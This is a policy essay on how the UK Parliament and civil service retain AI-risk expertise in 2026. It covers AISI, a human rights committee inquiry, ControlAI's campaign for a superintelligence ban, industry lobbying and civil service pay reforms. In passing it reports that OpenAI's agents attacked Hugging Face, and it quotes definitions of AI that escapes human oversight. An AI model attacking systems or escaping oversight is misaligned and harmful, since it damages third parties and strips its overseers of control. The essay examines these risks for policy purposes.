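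Those years were favourable for an AI institute, however, because every government since 2023 has wanted one and its funding has grown. It is not yet clear whether the institute can keep its specialists when a minister wants to save money, or when public attention moves elsewhere for a couple of years and companies are still offering millions.

Concentrating specialists in one place also makes a bad decision more damaging. If DSIT had spread them among several departments and regulators, a reorganisation would have disrupted only some of them. Because they are together, one Prime Minister can move them all, and one foreign government can cut off most of Britain's official access to frontier models. The few companies that supply AISI with models could also hire its staff. Even if these companies intend no harm, a researcher who hopes to work for one of them may hesitate to write a damning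 report on its model, although most of the people who turned down the developers' salaries are unlikely to be so easily swayed.

Spreading the same 100 people across departments would probably be worse. Testing a frontier model takes a team with shared equipment, and half a dozen experts in each department could not have done the work on Mythos in six days. A better response to the concentration is for other parts of the state to know enough to use and question AISI's work, which is where Whitehall seems weakest. In December 2026, Politico's Andrew McDonald called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander", according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He was exaggerating, since Lord Vallance chairs the AI Taskforce and Ilott runs it.

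AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week. AISI had published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* seven months earlier, and AISI's chief technology officer was Burnham's AI adviser for his first ten weeks in Downing Street. Some commentators believe it still took a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a four-page letter to get his full attention.

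## Who supplies the AI knowledge that Parliament does not hold itself?

Some MPs and peers took up the dangers of advanced AI well before Burnham gave the subject his full attention. Within a week in September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, more than 70 members of both Houses signed a letter asking Burnham to support it, and a parliamentary committee recommended outlawing the most powerful AI systems. Most of the knowledge these members used came from outside Parliament. ControlAI, a small campaign group, drafted the bill and published the letter.

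### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, began an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protects people from harm by AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, according to its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham who works on law, ethics and computing, advised the committee. Varuna De Silva, then Parliament's research lead on AI, briefed it on frontier models.

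The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from witnesses with very different interests. One afternoon in October 2025, members questioned four rights campaign groups, including Amnesty International UK and Big Brother Watch, according to the committee's transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Later they heard from regulators and a researcher at LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. At the last hearing, on 25 February 2026, they questioned Meta, Microsoft and the AI minister on subjects including existential risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

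The Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on 14 September with 233 paragraphs and 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). The committee wanted the AI law that ministers had promised in the King's Speech of July 2024. It also wanted a single regulator that would test systems, approve high-risk ones in advance and take dangerous ones off the market. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, which would gain a basis in law, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

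Peers on the communications committee had asked for something close to this in their 2024 report on large language models. The human rights committee's introduction credits four other committees with earlier work, among them the Lords AI committee of 2018, but does not name the communications committee. (The list ends with "and others".)

Most of the report is about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions that AI helped to make, with less on severe risk. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes witnesses' warnings about models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The committee made one sweeping recommendation, to prohibit very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and superintelligence, if they risked widespread and very serious harm. The ban could cover systems that several AI companies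 say they are trying to build.

But the Joint Committee on Human Rights doesn't mention this ban in the report's summary or in its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The notice gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data as examples of what to ban. An MP who read only the summary and the notice would have missed the most drastic measure the committee asked for.

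The hearings ended five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so members could not question anyone about the attack. They admitted that no report could keep pace with AI. But they were encouraged that Narayan kept the AI brief when the government changed, which they thought helped keep their evidence relevant.

Ministers missed the 14 November deadline for a reply. The charity Privacy International, which had given evidence, joined others in complaining to Burnham, according to its *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. When the government replied later that month, it did not commit to an AI bill, a new regulator or a statutory AISI, and said it would keep the law under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

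### How ControlAI works in Parliament

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that, besides the ban, the bill contains criminal offences with possible prison sentences, controls on the inputs needed to build a superintelligence, and a duty on the government to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI had released the text a day earlier and said it had drafted the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

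The letter to Burnham followed on 11 September. Stan reports that its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They ranged from Labour's John McDonnell to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to build a coalition against superintelligence. The government refused to back the bill, but in November Burnham put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and proposed an international "Manchester Compact", according to 10 Downing Street. The signatories got part of what they asked for, although none of the four guardrails Burnham proposed is a ban, and AISI's warnings are a more obvious cause of his proposals than the letter.

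ControlAI, a non-profit founded and run by Andrea Miotti, says it has worked in Westminster since November 2024 and has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. It advises on legislation, amendments and debates, and on its website it invites parliamentarians to get in touch if they would like to "table our bill".

The most detailed account of ControlAI's methods is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare this conflict of interest. They also want donors to give ControlAI more money, which gives them a reason to present it favourably. By their account, about three full-time advisers began with no contacts and held more than 160 meetings in 16 months. By May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatures on a statement calling for binding rules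 on the most powerful AI, 93 of them from Westminster and the rest from the devolved legislatures. By comparison, the climate campaign Zero Hour took five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians.

Of the politicians who met the campaign and had not already supported it, nearly half signed afterwards. People who accept such a meeting are probably already curious, so the figure probably overstates the effect of the meetings. It still suggests that many members had no settled view, and that a few people with time to visit them could persuade them of one. Parliament's own AI post was part-time, and was vacant in the autumn.

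Members who signed ControlAI's statement agreed that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". This is a stronger claim than the government's experts have made. AISI's directors were much less certain in their November letter to Burnham. A member who wanted binding rules as insurance against a possible disaster could agree with AISI and still find ControlAI's wording too confident.

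ControlAI also supplies definitions. In March 2026 Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to the cyber security bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The test in Sobel's September bill, which is based on getting round the authorities, seems broader because it does not mention international stability. Members with no independent help on the drafting could easily miss the change.

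ControlAI has been fairly open about its role, as have some of the politicians it helps. Lord Fairfax thanked the group in the Lords chamber for helping him prepare his speech on superintelligence, according to Westminster Brief. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists its signatories, who include two members of the human rights committee, Sobel and Afzal Khan. A third committee member, Sir Desmond Swayne, has also signed, according to lgonza.

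Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill the day before the human rights committee, which lists him as its chair, agreed to recommend banning the same kind of system. ControlAI's draft may have influenced the committee's report, but Lord Alton chaired the meeting, ten members attended, and they had more than a year of evidence to consider. Members can also sign a statement because it matches a view they reached on their own.

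ControlAI's list of supporters is useful for retaining expertise, though the group may not have intended this. It includes Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister until the 2024 election, Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2018 AI committee, and Lord Griffiths, who sat on the inquiry into large language models. These people dispersed when their committees and governments ended, and the campaign group brought some of them together again. The list omits people who know the subject equally well but think ControlAI is wrong.

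### What companies and sceptics supply

AI companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, compared with about one with ControlAI, in official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025. In DSIT's meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its AI company, Google DeepMind, had 37 meetings with DSIT, more than the 28 held by everyone outside the industry combined.

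Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, such as discussing investment or data centres, so the count of meetings doesn't measure how often anyone discussed safety. It is also weak evidence of how often companies meet MPs, because MPs don't have to disclose their meetings. A company could be visiting as many backbenchers as ControlAI does without outsiders knowing.

Companies pay for this work, through in-house teams and hired lobbyists, so contact can continue when one lobbyist leaves. They want rules they can accept. In CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025), Miotti accuses them of lobbying governments to stall regulation. At the human rights committee's last hearing, the companies said they would welcome more consistent standards around the world. Global standards take years to negotiate, which would suit a company that wanted delay. But they would also save companies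 from having to follow dozens of different laws, and ControlAI wants an international agreement too.

Companies also supply some of the most serious warnings. In the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, a peer quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warning that individuals could use AI to make biological weapons capable of killing millions (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Two days before he faced the Liaison Committee, Burnham asked Amodei and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how worried they were. Executives might exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, or to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But they also see unreleased models before almost anyone else, so it would be foolish to ignore their warnings.

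Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, relied on Amodei and AISI to argue for a pause. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argued that countries had agreed to ban chemical weapons and that Britain had regulated fertility treatment early. Mondaq reports that the Cabinet Office rejected a kill switch because blocking AI in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing it elsewhere.

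Other sceptics doubt that AI needs special treatment. Privacy International told the human rights committee to treat AI like any other technology and expect it to comply with human rights. The group is mainly concerned with how governments and companies use personal data now. It says Britain has been missing chances to regulate AI for nearly a decade, and it supports an AI bill for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence.

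At a hearing described in Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, regulators were sceptical about the single new regulator the committee wanted and preferred a body to coordinate the 13 or more that already deal with AI. The equality regulator said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012. These witnesses know the existing law well and have budgets and responsibilities to protect. A law firm raised a similar doubt from the business side. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warned that one body might lack the specialist knowledge to understand AI in both hospitals and legal services.

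### All-party groups, learned societies and think tanks

All-party groups are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest. They can publish what they like, but neither House approves it. The Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, which dates from the 1940s, is an all-party group despite its name. Membership fees fund it, and its members include universities and learned societies as well as politicians. The societies can use it to present their subjects to lawmakers. The Institution of Chemical Engineers, for example, was the partner for a discussion in the Palace of Westminster in October 2025.

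The Parliamentary and Scientific Committee's journal, *Science in Parliament*, is supposed to keep members of Parliament up to date with science. The lead article in a 2025 issue is an enthusiastic account of AI in public services by Sam Medhat, who runs an innovation institute. He sensibly wants a named official to answer for every AI agent. But he calls AISI by a name it had dropped months earlier and dates its launch to January 2024, about two months after it actually launched. An MP who relied on the article would have learned much more about AI's potential benefits for councils than about its risks to them.

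The group's MPs can lose their seats, but its office and the societies that belong to it remain. Some charities provide similar continuity by running all-party groups themselves. lgonza and the co-author report that Results UK, which campaigns against poverty, has built groups with more than 375 parliamentary members over 40 years. An outside organisation can still lose many of its contacts in an election. The Conservative Environment Network, which recruits from only one party, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has contacts across parties, which should protect it better, but it has not yet been through a general election.

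Think tanks have more time than campaigners to study a policy in detail, and members often cite them to strengthen an argument. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a speaker told colleagues "do not just listen to me" and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of the government (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The institute studies how AI affects people and society, and was set up and is funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. One of the institute's directors also gave evidence to the human rights committee.

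A think tank's name can lend authority to views that are not its own. RUSI, a defence and security think tank, published a guest commentary calling for a ban on superintelligence. RUSI clearly labelled it as a guest piece, but an MP who received only a quotation might think it stated RUSI's own position.

### Do competing sources correct one another?

The Lords inquiry into large language models warned in 2024 about regulatory capture. Lobbying can cause it, but so can officials' lack of technical knowledge, which leaves them dependent on a narrow group of private experts. The committee wanted better technical training for officials, and it wanted critics to challenge policies while officials were still making them. It did not want the government to avoid industry.

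DSIT's meetings fit that warning, since officials who hear from industry nine times as often as from everyone else may come to see AI as the industry does. Ministers' next steps are less clear evidence of this. Baroness Stowell, the inquiry's chair, wrote in a letter published by the Communications and Digital Committee that the government's inaction on copyright amounted to "de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". But ministers later gave ground on copyright, after a long campaign by musicians, publishers and others who stood to lose money.

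Severe AI risk has no lobby equivalent to the music industry. A catastrophe would harm almost everyone, but few people have a business reason to spend years lobbying against it. ControlAI partly fills this gap. Without it, members would probably have heard far less about loss of control, and an imbalance in favour of the companies might have gone unnoticed. But because ControlAI succeeded, a large share of the members who care about the subject learned about it from one group with a fixed conclusion.

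Competition between sources of advice worked reasonably well in the human rights inquiry. Regulators argued against a new regulator, companies argued for global standards, and members could question both and compare their answers with those of rights groups. The committee did not fully side with any of them, and anyone can check the transcripts to see who said what. Private briefings have none of these safeguards. No sceptic is in the room to object when ControlAI meets an MP or Google meets a minister.

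Even well-chosen sources also can't provide facts that nobody has released. On 19 November 2026 Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Much of the case for it came from the industry, including disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about their own systems and a warning from an engineer who had left Anthropic, according to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. The House of Lords Library had drawn on AISI for its briefing on loss of control, and AISI needs developers to give it their models.

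An MP who hears opposite interpretations of the attack on Hugging Face from a campaigner and a company lobbyist can decide which makes more sense. Neither could have corrected the other if OpenAI and Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack. In December 2026, the government's plan to make companies report such incidents was still going through Parliament.

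## Which reforms would keep more expertise, and what is the evidence for them?

Few reforms that might keep expertise in Westminster have strong evidence supporting them. Senior officials have stayed in their posts longer since 2022, when the government told them to expect to stay three years. Peers once got a new response from ministers by following up on an old AI report. Most of the larger 2026 plans bring experts into government faster but do little to keep them there.

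### Paying people to stay

In June 2026 Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the quickest way for an official to get a pay rise is to move, which she called "obviously the wrong incentive" (transcript, *The work of the Cabinet Office*, 2026). The MP Peter Lamb had told her that a third of officials change department every two years. Published turnover figures suggest that at most a tenth do, but Romeo agreed that the pay system needed to change.

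The government has tried to use pay to reduce turnover before. In 2018 it largely stopped giving senior officials a raise for moving to another job at the same level, but it offered little reward for staying. *Pay reform for the senior civil service* (Nickson, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) reports that officials said such raises had become rarer, but it found no clear data to confirm this. In 2022–23 about a third of senior officials still left or changed roles.

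Departments can also pay a temporary "pivotal role allowance" to senior officials who lead a project or have a rare specialism. The average award in 2020 was £20,000. Departments agreed only 137 of these allowances between 2013 and 2021, about 23 of them for policy officials, far too few to affect turnover. The allowances may suit AI risk teams better than the civil service as a whole, because a team can lose much of its expertise when one or two people leave, and two average awards would cost £40,000. Colleagues might resent the allowances, and an official might leave as soon as hers ended, but she could have trained somebody else by then.

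In 2021 the government was planning to give senior officials raises as their skills, knowledge and experience grew, at an estimated cost of £45 million. Nickson and colleagues found wide support for the plan, but thought it would do little by itself to reduce turnover, because promotion prospects matter more than pay. They also wanted a new career path for specialists who stay in one post. Savings on recruitment and training would probably not cover the cost of the raises, because excess turnover costs the whole civil service an estimated £74 million a year at most. A stronger argument for the raises is that they would improve the advice ministers get.

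Ministers did not introduce pay progression for the whole senior civil service until May 2026, and their scheme rewards performance rather than accumulated expertise. It gives raises to those who "deliver for the public at an exceptional level", according to the UK government's *Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister rewards the doers not the talkers*. An official who remembers the promises AI companies have made since 2023 might not be judged exceptional in a year when no minister asks about them.

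The scheme is also small. Hannah Keenan welcomed it in *Government is right to start tackling the knotty issue* but pointed out that it uses only 1 per cent of the senior pay bill. If a fifth of senior officials shared that money, each would get a raise of about 5 per cent, half of what a promotion can bring. Junior officials, who do much of the detailed work on AI, get nothing from it. The Cabinet Office has said it will consider extending the scheme to them. But the Treasury offered departments no extra money for pay awards in 2026–27, according to the UK government's *Government evidence to the Senior Salaries Review Body* (2025), so departments would probably have to cut something else to fund it.

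### Minimum terms and subject communities

A minimum term costs much less. Senior officials have been staying in post longer, which suggests that the government's expectation that they stay three years may have helped, although recruitment freezes could explain part of the rise. If an AI team's annual turnover fell from 18 to 12 per cent, roughly an extra one in eight of its members would still be there after three years.

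The expectation seems to have had less effect on technical specialists. In 2024–25, 13.9 per cent of senior officials in digital, data and technology jobs left the civil service and another 17.3 per cent moved to a new department, according to *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications* (Dunton, 2026). Exit interviews suggested that departments would have preferred to keep 60 per cent of all senior leavers.

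The government could write a three-year term into contracts, but a specialist with an offer from an AI company could still resign, and some good candidates would not apply. Ministers could also be stuck with an official who was bad at the job. It might be better to link the term to the work, so that an official could leave once a bill had passed or after working beside her successor for two months.

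Tamara Finkelstein proposed "policy anchors", communities of policy officials who work on the same subject. Grama and Thomas report that one for climate and the environment was already emerging. Officials could change departments and still belong to their community, which would give them training and a recognisable career in one field. After the reorganisation of July 2026, newcomers in any department that took over DSIT's work could have used such a community to find the people who had worked on AI before.

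Communities would reduce the knowledge lost each time someone moves, though they would not make anyone stay in a post. There is little evidence yet of how well they work. Grama and Thomas also warn that officials who specialise too much can become less flexible and less open to other ideas. I also worry that a community with no influence over pay or promotion could easily end up doing little more than circulating emails.

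Singapore went further and gave its top officials longer postings. Aaron Maniam said at a panel event that the people who dealt with these officials welcomed the change. This is encouraging, because they could compare the officials who stayed longer with those they had dealt with before. But it is a single remark, and it does not show whether the officials gave better advice or how much longer they remembered earlier decisions.

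### Which plans survived the change of Prime Minister?

In January 2026 Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, used the Cabinet Office's *Move fast, fix things* to announce plans for taskforces that could hire outside experts quickly on short-term appointments, with fewer checks and direct access to the top of government. He also expanded the No10 Innovation Fellows, a scheme for technical specialists, to 30 people, and promised a National School of Government and Public Services.

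By July, Jones was telling a conference that he was "potentially redundant in a couple of weeks", according to the Cabinet Office's *Remaking the state*. Civil Service World's *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet* reports that Burnham left Jones's post empty and gave Haigh responsibility for civil service reform. Burnham also replaced all eight Cabinet Office ministers, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. Most of the programme survived these changes.

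| Plan | Position in late 2026 | Likely effect on expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforces | Burnham set up one for AI in July | Experts arrive faster, often for short periods |
| Innovation Fellows | In 19 departments by July; plans under Burnham unclear | Experts arrive faster; some of their tools remain |
| National School | Opened in October | More officials learn the basics |
| Raises for the best senior officials | Romeo wants to go further | Some senior officials have a reason to stay |
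| Smaller civil service | Burnham's own plan, from July | Depends on who leaves |
| Review of how the civil service is organised | Due in spring 2027 | Could support specialist careers or disrupt teams again |

A taskforce can keep its experts if it becomes permanent, as the Frontier AI Taskforce did when it became AISI. Burnham's AI Taskforce will have a prime ministerial adviser on AI, according to *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026), but an adviser can leave even sooner than an official. Short appointments attract people who would never take a permanent government job, so ending them would probably lose the government more expertise than it saved.

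The Innovation Fellows scheme has a similar weakness. Jones described a fellow who built AI tools with staff at Wandsworth prison within months, and other prisons have begun to use some of them. The tools can stay in use after the fellow leaves, but somebody has to maintain them. Romeo told MPs in June that she would look at expanding the scheme.

Jones also wanted to choose senior officials more for their experience of frontline services, innovation and private companies, and less for writing policy. This could help an engineer from an AI company get a senior post, but it could also hold back an official who had spent five years on AI policy and give her another reason to move.

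The National School of Government and Public Services opened near York on 27 October. Its AI courses range from cutting clerical work to cloud engineering, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minister launches new campus for National School of Government* (2026). These courses teach useful skills, but they do not teach officials to judge whether a frontier model is safe. The school already trains specialists through a College for National Security and could also train specialists in AI risk. If officials about to leave an AI team helped write an AI risk course, it would pass on some of what they know.

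Training is expensive and easy to cut. In August ministers agreed contracts worth £456 million for civil service training, partly to speed up the new school, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers agree £456m contracts for civil service training* (2026). David Cameron's government declared the generalist dead in 2012. That same year it abolished an earlier National School, which had grown out of the Civil Service College of 1970, to save money, according to Tribune Online's *From ASCON to National School of Government*.

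Burnham's main reform is to move power and money from Whitehall to local leaders, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Rewiring the State* (2026). The Institute for Government thinks the idea of a slimmer Whitehall focused on national responsibilities is compelling. AI risk is a national responsibility, so the teams working on it could gain from fewer competing priorities. But if the government shrinks the civil service by inviting people to leave, AI specialists will be among those with the best offers elsewhere. Romeo expects moves between central government and the rest of the public sector to become normal, according to Civil Service World's *Moves between central government and wider public sector ‘will become the norm’* (2026). Such moves would broaden officials' experience but could shorten their time in each post.

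In her lecture of 10 November, Romeo promised to reward valuable expertise and people who see work through to the end. She also wants fewer officials to move to similar jobs for more money, according to UA.News' *Antonia Romeo announces changes to UK civil service performance assessment*. These aims address the loss of expertise more directly than anything in Jones's January programme. Burnham supports her vision, but Romeo told MPs in June that properly reviewing pay and pensions would take much more than a few weeks. In response to the lecture, the Institute for Government think tank's *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric* called for urgent action.

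### Why earlier reforms faded

Romeo's promises resemble many earlier ones. Matthew Collins's *Is this really the ‘end of the generalist’?* reviews the lessons of 150 years of civil service reform, in the hope that they won't need to be identified again. Tom Sasse put much of the blame for earlier reforms falling short on leaders who moved on too soon. Civil Service World's *New paper calls for 'non-negotiable' culture change* (2026) reports that the Effective Government Forum blames reformers for concentrating on structures and policies while neglecting culture.

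Both explanations fit the evidence on turnover. A pay rise for staying will have a limited effect while colleagues regard anyone who stays as a "dud", and changing that attitude takes longer than most reformers stay in post. In December 2024, Keir Starmer gave Romeo's predecessor, Chris Wormald, the job of completely rewiring the British state. Wormald left little more than a year later, after the shortest term of any Cabinet Secretary, according to Thomas and Keenan's *Keir Starmer’s next cabinet secretary must learn the lessons*.

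Romeo has already outlasted the Prime Minister who appointed her, which probably helped Jones's programme survive. If she stays for several years, she can check whether officials do remain in their posts longer. Her successor could continue the work more easily if departments had to publish how often staff change jobs internally, because current figures mostly miss these moves.

### What Parliament could change

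Ireland's parliament has a joint committee on AI, which has asked to become permanent. Its request is weak evidence that permanence works, since most committees would want to continue. But Westminster has a good reason to consider a similar committee, because AISI falls outside the remits of the two Commons committees that cover science and business. A joint committee of MPs and peers could also keep some experience after an election, because its peers would keep their seats and could rejoin it.

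Making an AI committee permanent would not be enough to keep its expertise. The Lords communications committee is permanent, yet all 13 members who wrote its report on large language models had left about two years later. An AI committee would also need something like Lord Hodgson's proposal to replace about a third of members each year. Two committee specialists would cost up to about £100,000 a year in salaries, plus the cost of clerks and other staff. The bigger risk is that other committees would leave AI to this one, which would lack the knowledge needed for copyright, weapons and medical AI.

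Parliament could more easily close the gap between its AI research leads. A lead costs up to £240,000 for two years, so a three-month overlap would cost up to £30,000. The outgoing lead could introduce the newcomer to committee staff and explain which questions members keep asking. UKRI would have to agree to stagger the leads' terms, or Parliament would have to pay for the overlap itself.

A four-year term would also halve the share of a lead's time spent learning how Parliament works. But fewer academics might apply, and members would hear one person's view of AI for twice as long. Parliament could start by requiring each departing lead to write a handover note and meet their successor, which would cost almost nothing.

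POST could employ a permanent AI specialist. This would cost about £50,000 a year before pension contributions at the salary the Commons offers committee specialists, much less than a research lead would cost. That salary probably wouldn't attract a leading AI researcher, but POST mainly needs someone who follows the field, keeps its contacts up to date and remembers what members asked last year. Oliver Bennett could fairly reply that POST's small staff can cover every subject because they do not specialise. If AI got its own specialist, supporters of climate science or genetics would want one too. A permanent specialist could also develop firm opinions about AI risk, so outside reviewers would have to keep checking the briefings.

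Committees could keep their specialist advisers available after an inquiry. The Commons used to do this until the end of each Parliament. At the Lords rate of £300 a day, five days a year would cost £1,500. The local government committee has shown that former advisers will come back. But an adviser may defend old advice, especially if the committee's report relied on it. If a committee asked Michael Wooldridge whether its 2024 forecast still held, it should also ask someone who had disagreed with the forecast, and check whether Wooldridge had taken on new work for an AI company since his original declaration.

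The House of Lords has already tested a way to revisit old recommendations. The Liaison Committee's follow-up to the 2018 AI report took only one hearing and kept the report in use after the committee that wrote it had disbanded.

Both Houses could require a committee to do this two or three years after any major report on AI. Each report could name the committee responsible and a date, so that the task did not depend on one interested peer. The period covered by the communications committee's forecast about catastrophic risk ends in February 2027, which would be an obvious time for a hearing.

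Committees guard their freedom to choose their own subjects, and new members might resent spending time on their predecessors' recommendations. Ministers could also repeat their earlier answers. A short hearing limited to the few recommendations that still matter would meet most of these objections. Members who did not sign the original report should lead the hearing, because they would find it easier to say that the report was wrong.
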